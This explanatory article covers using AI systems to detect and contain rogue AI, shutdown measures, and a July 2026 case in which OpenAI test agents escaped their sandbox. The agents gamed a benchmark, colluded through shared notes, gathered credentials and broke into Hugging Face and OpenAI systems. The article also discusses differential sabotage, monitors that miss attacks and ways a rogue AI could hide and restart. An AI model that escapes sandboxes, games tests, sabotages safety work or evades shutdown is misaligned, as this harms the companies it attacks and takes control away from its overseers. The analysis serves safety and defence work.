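# Using AI systems to fight a rogue AI, and the risk of creating a second one

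## What does it mean to fight a rogue AI with other AI systems?

Fighting a rogue AI with AI means using one or more AI systems to detect, analyse, contain or remove another AI system that people no longer control. Little has been written about it. In a framework for handling loss-of-control incidents, Gruetzemacher (2026) points out that researchers have written a great deal about preventing them but very little about what to do once one has begun. He divides the work of handling an incident into response (containing the system and neutralising the threat) and resilience (preparing infrastructure and institutions). AI could help with both, and in July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used it against AI agents that had broken into its systems. The idea is at least fifteen years old, and so is the worry that the defending AI might get out of control too.

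### The basic terms

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions through software tools, with little or no human direction between steps. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes agents as AI tools "empowered to take action on their own". For example, a system that logs in to a company's cloud-computing account and shuts down servers by itself is an agent, but a chatbot that only suggests ways to cut the company's cloud-computing bill is not.

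A system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that the people responsible for it did not want. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023) traces the problem to a difficulty that also affects contracts. Nobody can write down everything they expect of another party, so a competent party can follow an instruction literally and still defeat its purpose. For example, the cost-cutting agent would be misaligned if nobody had told it to keep the company's backups and it deleted them to save money.

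Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the think tank RAND, sets two conditions for loss of control: AI systems operate in ways that developers or users did not intend, and they do so outside human control. Deleting the backups meets only the first condition if an administrator can stop the deletions by closing the agent's account. But if the agent has copied itself to a rented server, and the copy keeps deleting files after the account is closed, the company has lost control. Vermeer calls the AI system responsible for such an event a rogue AI.

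The example is deliberately small because the definition sets no minimum of harm. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) rates these events by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. One stray agent on one rented server may score low on both. Vermeer's paper covers only extreme cases, in which a rogue AI has spread across the world, or soon will, and threatens human well-being on a large scale.

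Bengio uses the phrase differently, to mean a powerful and dangerous AI system that attempts to carry out harmful goals, whether or not a human wanted the outcome. An AI that a terrorist group builds and steers would be rogue in Bengio's sense but not in Vermeer's, because the group still controls it. Police can arrest the group's members, or a government can threaten them. Vermeer's sense describes a harder case for defenders, who can act only against the system itself because nobody controls it.

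### What a defending AI might do

A defending AI could do anything from reading records to breaking into strangers' computers. In rising order of freedom to act, the jobs are these:

1. Reading logs. Computers record logins, file transfers and commands, and an AI system can go through millions of entries to reconstruct what an intruder did. It needs permission to read and nothing more.
2. Detecting intrusions. The system watches activity as it happens and raises an alarm. It still changes nothing, though people will act on its alarms and relax when there are none.
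3. Patching flaws. The system finds weaknesses in software and repairs them, so it needs permission to alter programs that other people depend on. A bad patch can break a service or open a new hole.
4. Isolating machines. The system cuts a computer off from the network, closes accounts or stops programs. If it picks the wrong computer, it may cut off a hospital ward or a payment system.
5. Taking computing resources away from the rogue AI. Vermeer discusses "digital vermin", self-copying programs that would spread to the machines a rogue AI is using and compete with it for processing time.
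6. Pursuing and deleting the rogue AI across other people's networks, the job for which Vermeer imagines a "hunter/killer AI".

The biggest jump is from isolating machines to competing for them. Up to that point, the defending AI works on computers whose owners have agreed to its presence and can switch it off. Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI would enter computers without the owners' permission and copy themselves as they went. Vermeer lists advanced offensive hacking skill as a requirement for both. He thinks it reasonable to assume that defenders could obtain it, because the rogue AI would presumably have it already. Defenders would therefore have to build into their own AI the same skill that makes the rogue AI hard to remove.

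The more dangerous jobs are also the more useful ones. A system that reads logs may show that a rogue AI has copied itself to a data centre abroad, but it cannot remove the copy. If the rogue AI is still inside one company's network, the first four jobs may be enough. Once copies are running on machines that belong to thousands of different owners, those jobs protect only the places where someone has deployed a defender. How much freedom the defending AI needs therefore depends a good deal on how early someone detects the problem, and detection is one of the safer jobs.

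The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for using AI labour widely in safety work, including monitoring for rogue activity and strengthening cybersecurity. He is hopeful that AI systems might greatly improve the general level of security if they could formally verify enough code, which means proving mathematically that it is secure. He considers "differential sabotage", in which AI systems deliberately do safety work badly while doing other work well, one of the most serious concerns about the whole approach. Even a system that can only read and report on logs could do this by leaving a few lines out of its report.

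Most of the work that Carlsmith describes also takes place before any emergency. Software companies can patch flaws for years in advance and check each repair. Pursuing a rogue AI calls for the most testing, but it can't begin until one exists, so it is the job most likely to start in a hurry.

### The dilemma

Put as an argument, the difficulty runs as follows:

1. A rogue AI acts faster than people can.
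2. Only another AI system can match it.
3. The AI systems available for defence come from the same methods that produced the rogue one.
4. A crisis leaves little time to check them.
5. Therefore defenders must either meet the rogue AI without the only thing that can match it, or release a system that may fail as the first one did.

Bengio provides most of the support for these premises. He imagines millions of computer viruses carrying out cyberattacks, coordinated in a way that no human team could devise, and says it seems logical to use help that is smarter than humans against an enemy that is too. He also says that nobody yet knows how to build an AI system that is guaranteed not to become misaligned. The defending system could therefore become misaligned as well. There would be little time to test it, because the rogue AI would keep spreading quickly during the tests.

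This means only that defenders would lack good grounds for confidence that the defending AI will work, not that it will probably fail. How much that matters depends on the task. A system that can read logs but can't act on them could mislead people, but it has no means of spreading. Cutting the power to a building doesn't require superhuman speed, though it helps only if the rogue AI is still running there. Preparation can also reduce the shortage of time, because engineers don't need to test a system from scratch during an emergency if they tested it thoroughly beforehand.

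The dilemma applies almost fully when an AI pursues a rogue AI across other people's networks. Vermeer doubts that a hunter/killer AI could be both strong enough to defeat a rogue AI and securely under human control, and he accepts that the two requirements may be incompatible. The hunter might lose if it lacks the rogue AI's independence.

Carlsmith describes a possible way out: a "sweet spot" period in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but, given the precautions around them, cannot disempower humanity. Better precautions would lengthen this period. He is not sure that people will be able to benefit from it, especially for long. Defenders also face the problem that a rogue AI might appear before the period begins or after it ends.

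### Where the idea came from

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an early and elaborate version of this idea, aimed at prevention, in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He suggested building a system somewhat more intelligent than humans, connecting it to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots, and giving it the task of keeping dangerous technology in check. He developed the proposal further in a journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines far more intelligent than humans transform the world, and the Nanny would delay it until people understood how to bring it about well. Its built-in goals would include strong inhibitions against changing those goals and against rapidly altering its own intelligence, and an order to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within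 200 years.

Goertzel argued that nobody can halt technical progress, that small groups can do ever more damage with it, and that people will grow less and less able to monitor it. He also assumed that a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely improve itself without limit. His case depends mostly on this assumption, because a Nanny with control of the world's robots would have to be very safe. He conceded that the risk of its makers specifying its goals badly was "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". One of the Nanny's goals would be to stay open to the suggestion that it had misread the others, but he admitted that it might misread that goal too. He concluded that the project would carry risk, and that people should weigh it against the alternatives.

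Critics also cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel replied that the argument applies to an AI competing for survival against rivals of roughly equal strength, and that the Nanny would have no such rivals unless somebody slipped past its defences. But a defending AI fighting a capable rogue AI would have such a rival, so by Goertzel's reasoning Omohundro's argument would apply to it.

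Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, took a much more relaxed view. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a Facebook post in which LeCun proposed answering a malevolent general AI with a narrow AI built only to destroy it. He reasoned that, given equal computing power, the narrow AI would win because it could devote everything to the fight, while the general AI also had to spend effort on taking over the world. LeCun marked the post as not really serious, and Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did not reply to the proposal.

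LeCun made the same claim, without calling it a joke, in a 2019 online argument whose transcript is titled *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He wrote that a machine designed solely to neutralise an evil superintelligent one would win every time with similar computing resources, "because specialized machines always beat general ones". The neuroscientist Tony Zador made a related suggestion of armed "protector robots", which the AI researcher Stuart Russell called "frankly terrifying", remarking that the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve. Bengio, who was moderating, took Russell to mean that the defensive robots could be misaligned too, and would be armed, which is an early form of the dilemma. LeCun replied that defensive AI would resemble police more than an army, with authority over AI systems but not over humans. But a limit on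 authority helps only if the system keeps to it, and the participants disagreed about whether people can build systems that do.

By January 2024, LeCun's argument had changed. Then Meta's chief AI scientist, he summed up his position in an interview with TIME as "my good AI against your bad AI" and said that "smarter, good AIs" would take down badly behaved ones, as police and armies do with people. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which freely available AI would not give to anyone. LeCun replied that many people in the United States own powerful weapons anyway. In his earlier argument, the defending AI won because it was specialised, and a specialised machine might have few other ways to do harm. In the later one, it wins because it is smarter, so it would be a worse problem than the rogue AI if it turned out to be misaligned.

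In a 2023 article, Bengio argued that regulation might fail, so humanity needs a "Plan B" of research on defensive AI that is itself safe. He warned that these systems could turn rogue if an operator seized them or if the operators lost control. He wanted several democracies to set up a network of nonprofit laboratories for the work, independent of governments though mostly publicly funded. The laboratories would share their advances with one another, so if one of them produced a rogue AI by accident or design, it would face several good AIs of at least equal capability.

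The proposal gives defenders more time, since the laboratories would do their work before a crisis, but it has drawbacks. Bengio wanted the defensive methods kept secret because a rogue AI could read anything on the internet and plan around it. Secrecy would also keep out most of the independent researchers who might find faults in the defending systems. He also wanted those systems to be more intelligent than rogue AIs, so the network would be building some of the most capable AI in the world to prepare for an accident with someone else's AI.

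In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio wrote that the safest kind of AI he can imagine has no agency. Such a system could read logs, suggest patches and advise the people who isolate machines, but it could not pursue a rogue AI across other people's networks.

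## What happened when Hugging Face used AI against intruding AI agents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's computers. Hugging Face detected them with the help of AI, shut them out, and used AI again to work out what they had done. A week after the agents had gone, it learned that they were OpenAI's. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) calls this the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack, although the security company Sysdig had reported a fully autonomous ransomware attack earlier that month. The defending AI only read records and reported on them, so the case tests the safest job a defending AI might do.

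### How the agents got in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent must find and exploit software flaws. To measure the most its models could do, the company switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 identifies the two models as GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, and a research model that did most of the work and that OpenAI never meant to release.

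On 8 July the agents escaped onto the internet through a service that supplied them with software packages. Over the next two days they took over an application on the cloud platform Modal, which became their base for the attack, and found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that people had left publicly exposed. They also left notes for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Redwood Research, which studied the agents' behaviour, estimates that there were roughly 1,200 of them.

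On Saturday 11 July, agents used flaws in Hugging Face's dataset-processing software to run their own commands on one of its machines. In under 13 hours they gained high-level access to several clusters (groups of machines managed together). By the end they had run code on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The break-in began as an attempt to cheat on the test. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes came from those 198. Most of the agents had already worked out the right answer from published code. But they had read a description of ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved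 their scores.

The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The agents had first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face machine early on Saturday, so they had been inside the company's systems for nearly two and a half days.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on its network, and a day later its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials. The companies then realised that they were probably investigating the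 same incident.

### Who did what in the defence

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes two uses of AI. A language model was already separating real warnings from daily noise in the company's security data, and a combination of these warnings revealed the break-in. Afterwards, AI agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events. They reconstructed the order of the attack, listed the credentials the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoys.

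People closed the flaws, removed the intruders' foothold, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Of the jobs listed in the previous section, the AI systems handled reading logs and detecting intrusions, while the staff handled patching and isolating machines, and nobody sent an AI system after the intruders.

While stopping the intrusion, the defenders did reach beyond their own network to retrieve some of the agents' logs from an application on Modal that the agents had taken over. Those logs made the detailed reconstruction possible. This account comes from the summary of a longer timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The summary mentions AI only for the next step, in which GLM-5.2 and other open-weight models deciphered most of the code that the agents had encrypted.

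Hugging Face detected the agents, but not early. They spent a whole weekend in its systems and had wide access before anyone cut them off. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend's warnings took longer to reach someone who could act on them.

OpenAI had a similar problem before the break-in. On 27 June, one of its monitoring tools raised an alarm about agents probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. A better detector would not have changed that decision. AI detection gives defenders time only if somebody is awake to receive the alarm, understands it and has the authority to stop the activity.

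### Hours instead of days

Hugging Face says AI analysis let it "do in hours what would usually take days". This is the company's own estimate, and the company gives no exact times or comparison with a human team, but a rough calculation can show whether the estimate is plausible.

Suppose an analyst needs one minute for each event. Then 17,000 events take 17,000 ÷ 60, or about 283 hours, which is seven weeks of eight-hour days for one person. Ten analysts sharing the work would need about 28 hours each, or three and a half working days. On that assumption "days" is fair for a team of ten and too low for a smaller one. But the one minute is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it:

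| Time per event | One analyst | Ten analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 47 hours | 5 hours |
| 1 minute | 283 hours | 28 hours (3.5 working days) |
| 5 minutes | 1,417 hours | 142 hours (18 working days) |

At ten seconds an event, ten people would also finish in hours. That pace could work for much of the material, because most of the agents' actions failed and led nowhere, as Fortune (2026) reports from the July timeline. The timeline also groups about 17,600 actions into some 6,280 clusters. Once someone had done that sorting, ten analysts spending a minute per cluster would need between ten and eleven hours. But a minute is far too short to decipher an encrypted program by hand, and working out how events fit together takes longer than reading them one by one.

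The calculation also leaves out the time people spent checking the AI's output. The saving would be small if they checked every event and could be very large if they checked only the important findings, but then they would be trusting the AI not to have overlooked anything. Hugging Face's claim is therefore believable, especially for a small team, but nobody has measured the saving.

Hugging Face also says that AI allowed it to "match the adversary's speed". The agents took 17,600 actions over about 108 hours, an average of nearly three a minute, and most of them came on a single day. If each action took a minute to read, keeping up with the average would require three analysts working around the clock, and the busiest day would require many more. An AI system could plausibly keep up with the agents when human analysts could not.

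But fast analysis can stop an intruder only while the intruder is still there. The full reconstruction runs up to the agents' last action, so Hugging Face can't have finished it until the agents had gone, though partial results may have helped the team shut them out. The finished analysis mainly helped staff decide which machines to rebuild and which credentials to replace during the clean-up. Speed still mattered then, because an intruder can come back as long as a stolen credential still works.

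### The guardrail lockout

The team turned to GLM-5.2 only after starting the log analysis with leading commercial models, which run on their developers' servers. The analysis required sending those models large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. Their guardrails, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests, blocked the work. Hugging Face concluded that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

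So during the incident the team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it on their own machines. Hugging Face did so, which also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, writes that the company used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack as well. Hugging Face itself mentions the model only in the analysis, and says the refusals came at the start of that analysis, after the alarm had gone off. The refusals therefore delayed the investigation but not the discovery of the attack. Hugging Face does not say how long the delay was.

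Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that defenders in an active incident can't have their tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads or getting your account flagged". He has a commercial interest here because his business is built around open models. The disclosure is more restrained and says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

The defenders might also have avoided the problem by applying for special access beforehand. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer their most capable hacking models through restricted programmes, which SC Media identifies as Trusted Access for Cyber and Project Glasswing. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, the blogger thezvi criticises Hugging Face for using the ordinary public services without having applied to any such programme, which he calls "a skill issue". On 21 July, in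 its first public statement about the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had now admitted Hugging Face to its programme.

The objection is partly fair, because an application made in June might have prevented the refusals in July. But GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models behind the intrusion, so Hugging Face might then have asked it to investigate a break-in it had helped carry out, without either company knowing. Defenders who don't know what is attacking them can't be sure that a hosted model is unconnected with the attacker. Running a model on their own machines at least keeps the investigation away from the company that developed the attacking model.

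Hugging Face initially guessed that the attacker was using either a hosted model whose guardrails had been bypassed or an open-weight model that never had any. In fact, OpenAI had lowered the guardrails itself for the test. Stricter guardrails on public models would not have stopped these agents, and the existing ones hindered the defenders.

### What had been vetted

The language model that sorted the security data was part of a working detection system before July, but Hugging Face had no model ready for the investigation. It advises others to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident", a lesson it says it learned from the lockout. The team used GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released only in mid-June, about four weeks before the attack, because it was capable, available and didn't refuse. The disclosure describes no earlier trial of the model on forensic work, no measurement of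 its error rate and no check for hidden faults.

This is a mild version of the dilemma described in the previous section, in which defenders hurriedly adopt an AI system because the approved ones won't do the job. The choice seems to have worked, but it could have gone wrong in at least two ways.

The simplest problem is error. Even an honest and competent analyst would have found the logs hard to read, because they contained decoys and records of events that had never happened. The Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem lists "hallucinated log artifacts", entries the agents had made up, among the signs of an AI-driven attack. One of its authors, writing for the security training organisation SANS, describes the task as forensics against an adversary that "fabricates evidence at volume, without meaning to". A language model doing the analysis can also invent things, so the final account could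 contain inventions from the attacking agents, the analysing model, or both.

The other danger is that the intruder could manipulate the AI system investigating it. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes produced text meant to mislead automated graders when trying to cheat on tests. It also found that the intruding agents were too ready to adopt goals from one another's messages. One had doubts about attacking Hugging Face but went ahead when another wrote "GO". An AI system investigating an intrusion has to read a great deal of text written by the intruder, and some of it might influence the system in the same way. There is no report that this happened to GLM-5.2, but the model had to read that text whether or not anyone had tested its resistance to manipulation.

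The staff's repairs limited the harm that either kind of failure could do. The SANS author recommends rebuilding machines from copies known to be clean rather than trusting a reconstruction that may be partly imaginary. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the credentials it knew the intruders had touched, and began replacing others as a precaution. If the AI had overlooked a stolen password, the wider replacement might still have included it. OpenAI later found two credentials among the agents' files, both of which Hugging Face had already replaced. This outside check confirms two out of a very large number of findings.

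### Removing the agents from one network

The intruding agents largely got what they were after, and thezvi wrote that "The attack succeeded." Hugging Face found that they had read five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test called CyberGym. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. The defence did stop the agents from staying longer, and perhaps from taking more.

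Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* mentions, without much enthusiasm, that one could present the case as a victory for AI in cybersecurity. We can't tell how much the AI contributed, because we can't know how the same security team would have done that weekend without it. Before OpenAI came forward, Delangue also attributed the successful defence to his company catching the attack "before the initiating humans were put in the loop". There were no such humans, so that can't be why the defence succeeded.

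Most of what is known about the defence also comes from the defenders. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. They studied how the agents behaved and did not audit Hugging Face's AI tools.

OpenAI could have used defensive AI earlier. It has AI systems that read its models' written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, although this estimate benefits from hindsight because the company improved its monitoring after studying the incident. An alarm at that point could have prevented the break-in, and an AI system can read the agents' reasoning without having the power to attack anything.

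The agents were also easier opponents than a rogue AI trying to survive. They were trying to get test answers, and they made thousands of attempts, most of which failed, leaving a lot of evidence for an AI system to sort. OpenAI did find that some of them stopped thinking about their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials that might help the group, which is closer to what people fear from a rogue AI. An AI system trying to survive might have worked slowly enough to avoid an alarm, hidden copies of itself on machines nobody was watching, or tampered with the tools defenders were using to look for it. Hugging Face's methods may work against such an opponent, but they haven't been tested against one.

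Whether these agents count as a rogue AI in Vermeer's sense is debatable. They clearly met his first condition, since they acted in ways that OpenAI did not intend. By September, OpenAI had stopped treating the incident as primarily a security problem. Its page *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributed it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". It is less clear whether the agents met the second condition, being outside human control. Nobody was controlling them while they were inside Hugging Face, but only because nobody at OpenAI had noticed what they were doing. They were running on OpenAI's computers the whole time, and OpenAI could turn them off.

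Hugging Face removed the agents from its own network on 13 July, but they went on working elsewhere. Over the following days, agents attacked OpenAI's internal systems, and on 19 July they gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. The activity ended only after OpenAI began stopping the tests. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, and by 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models. It found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

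## Could people stop a rogue AI without using other AI?

People can stop some rogue AIs without help from another AI. Every AI system needs electricity and chips to run, and a network to spread, so people can try to cut these off. OpenAI ended the July 2026 incident roughly this way, by stopping the tests and shutting down the models behind them. It could do so because the agents were still running on its own computers.

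*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that an off switch works only if people notice the dangerous activity in time, can reach the components it is running on, and can interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. The possible measures range from unplugging one building to setting off nuclear weapons in space, and all three conditions become harder to meet as the measures get bigger.

### Cutting off a data centre

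Disconnecting a data centre from its main and backup power supplies stops everything running inside it. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list this among the emergency measures that one country could take and another could verify. The second country could, for example, check the building's power draw. Any other computing in the building would stop too, so they recommend housing AI chips separately. Staff could instead unplug only the AI servers.

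Knowing which building to unplug is harder. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres. Their developers know where those are but wouldn't know about a copy that had put itself on a rented or hijacked machine. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis suggest tracing copies through their internet addresses. They consider shutdown fairly straightforward if the AI has stayed inside data centres, but don't know whether it is feasible if the AI has spread to personal computers.

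Governments could also switch off every large data centre and still miss some copies. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts. They also estimate that 100,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips draw about 130 megawatts, so a 10-megawatt site could power about 7,700. If one copy of a rogue AI needed 64 chips, a site just under 10 megawatts, too small to be counted among the 500, could run about 120 copies.

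Cutting a site's network connection is gentler. The AI keeps running, but it can't copy itself elsewhere or send commands to other machines. Hugging Face did this on 13 July, which protected its own network, but the agents kept operating elsewhere.

A company can also take away an agent's credentials. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt anything from a single request to a whole company account and then block the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. The product would presumably be less effective against an agent that had collected other people's credentials, as the agents in July had.

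People can carry out all of these measures without AI, but companies increasingly rely on AI to detect when the measures are needed. Under OpenAI's new rules, when its AI monitor raises an alarm, staff must pause the activity unless they can determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company wants shutdown to eventually be fully automatic in severe cases.

The monitor can also miss attacks, and an off switch doesn't help if nobody notices the attack. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring ten times against 40 specially designed simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them.

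### Off-switches inside the chips

If nobody knows where the rogue AI is running, chips that shut themselves down would help. Under several proposals, an AI chip would regularly check for a valid licence from a regulator and shut down when the licence ran out. The regulator could then stop a chip by declining to renew its licence, without sending anyone to the building.

The quickest way to make chips require a licence would be to change their firmware, the basic software built into them. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that existing chips with certain common security features could support such licences within a year. Someone with physical access and the right equipment might still bypass the licence check.

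*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a stronger version for future chips. Each chip would have thousands of small "security blocks", each independently checking for a valid licence and blocking an essential operation if it found none. An attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this kind of enforcement as largely theoretical. New chips take years to design and manufacture, and replacing the old ones would take even longer.

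These designs are mainly a defence against smugglers and hostile governments. A rogue AI couldn't physically tamper with a chip unless it had robots or human helpers, so the designs' weakness to physical attack would matter less. But it might be very good at attacking software, including the software that issues the licences.

The length of the licence matters too. With 30-day licences, a rogue AI could keep running for up to 30 days after the regulator decided to stop it. One-hour licences would stop it much sooner, but a fault at the regulator could shut down every licensed chip in the world within an hour.

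The regulator would also need to know which chips the rogue AI was using. Otherwise it would have to withhold licences for all of them, including those running any defending AI. Even then it would miss ordinary computers, since Scher and Thiergart think it is likely infeasible to bring all consumer hardware under such a system. A rogue AI that needs specialised chips would have far fewer machines to hide on than one that can run on a laptop.

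Barnett and colleagues stress that governments would have to build such mechanisms and start tracking the location of AI chips before an emergency.

### Shutting down the internet

If a rogue AI has already spread around the world, people might try to stop its copies from communicating. Vermeer's RAND paper examines three ways to do this. It covers only measures with global reach that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice, so its results are of little use for judging local power cuts or a shutdown that many countries had prepared together.

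**Disabling routing.** The internet is made up of many separate networks that announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If the large "Tier 1" networks at its core all withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. The US government would need to control nearly all of these networks at the same time, and most are probably based abroad. Vermeer also doubts that this would stop a highly capable AI, which might set up new routes through smaller or private networks.

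People could also try to disable the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer thinks this might be the more feasible option, because the US government could press the American operators directly and ask allies to deal with the rest.

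But the 13 servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and many other machines store recent answers, so it would probably take about a day for most lookups to fail. A rogue AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, since people need the domain name system only because they can't remember long strings of numbers.

**Disconnecting the exchange points.** Networks meet at internet exchange points, more than 1,000 of which have at least two networks connected. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect the whole internet quickly enough. He thinks disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and certain groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites, private cables and connections within countries would still carry some. That might be enough for a rogue AI that sends small messages.

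Even a complete shutdown of the internet would only contain the rogue AI. Copies already on working computers could keep running, though they couldn't spread or coordinate with distant copies. That might prevent a great deal of harm, but people would still have to find and delete every copy. They would have to organise the search without the internet, while banks, emergency services and industrial plants were also trying to operate without it.

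Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing a rogue AI from neutralising it, which means removing the threat before people lift the restrictions that contain it. Otherwise the threat may return. He imagines a rogue AI that splits its parameters among many personal devices and leaves behind a small program to monitor the news. When the program finds reports that the restrictions are ending, it restarts the AI. The AI would run very slowly across so many devices, but it would have learned from its first attempt.

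The surest remedy Gruetzemacher offers is to leave the networks disconnected indefinitely or replace the equipment. He doubts that anybody would choose this unless the damage had been close to existential, and reconnecting would be very tempting if the AI stayed quiet. He thinks RAND's proposed hunter/killer AI would be more useful at this stage than during containment, since it can't cut off power or networks quickly. If he is right, people might contain a rogue AI without another AI but still want one to help remove it.

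### Nuclear electromagnetic pulse

The most drastic measure Vermeer considers is detonating nuclear warheads in space. The resulting electromagnetic pulse would induce high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground and might destroy the electronics the rogue AI depends on.

At the peak field strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, enough to ruin small components attached to it. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field to about a tenth, leaving 50 volts. Vermeer suspects that large data centres would provide considerable shielding, so the pulse might leave many of its main targets undamaged.

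One detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take roughly 150 detonations. The atmosphere would also need time to recover between detonations, though how much is unknown. Vermeer uses a tenth only as an illustration, and fewer detonations would do if a weaker pulse were enough.

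The plan would make sense only if four assumptions held:

1. The pulse would damage enough electronics. Nobody can find this out without setting off a real one.
2. The United States would have enough suitable warheads and could deliver them to the right places.
3. The pulse would hurt the rogue AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back.
4. Other nuclear powers would not take it for an attack and retaliate.

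Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially if the pulse had to be global. The third looks particularly doubtful, because the pulse might wreck the power grid while leaving shielded machines and backups intact.

If defenders knew where the rogue AI was running, they could cut the power there and do far less damage. Otherwise, they would have to cover enormous areas without knowing whether they had reached it. Vermeer concludes that AI tools appear more likely to work than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, though he calls them highly speculative.

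### The unplugging exercise

In a scenario exercise in Washington, players responded to a rogue AI in the simplest way, by arranging an international shutdown and unplugging all the servers. The machine-learning researcher David Scott Krueger describes the exercise in a newsletter post, *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*. It was based on *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of very rapid AI progress, and the players included well-known AI thinkers and current or former government officials. The AI in the exercise went rogue so conspicuously that nobody could miss the warning.

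The players took a few months to complete the shutdown, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end of the game, they largely agreed that they had lost, because the AI would probably find some way to rebuild its power. Krueger thinks it didn't help that they had also switched off all the AIs that might have competed with it.

We can't estimate how likely this outcome is from one exercise. The players judged that they would lose, but they didn't play out the defeat. Their judgment also depended on the assumption that the AI was superintelligent and could survive on a few machines. A different group might have moved faster. Krueger's account is also a short recollection that doesn't include the rules of the game. RAND ran its own rogue-AI scenario four times (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*), but even four runs would be too few to estimate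 a probability.

The game is better evidence of a gap in the plan than of the point about competing AIs. If a shutdown takes months and an AI can copy itself in much less time, unplugging the servers may come too late, no matter who is playing. Nobody replayed the game with the competing AIs left on, and a faster shutdown might have helped just as much as keeping them running.

Krueger is unsure that the other AIs would have saved the players. He suspects they would have needed to be smart and free enough to match the rogue one, and he asks whether winning that way would mean racing to hand power to AI systems. But a general shutdown also removes a possible defence along with the threat. Vermeer's example of a layered response avoids some of this problem by deploying AI tools before restricting the internet.

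### Which rogue AIs could hardware measures stop?

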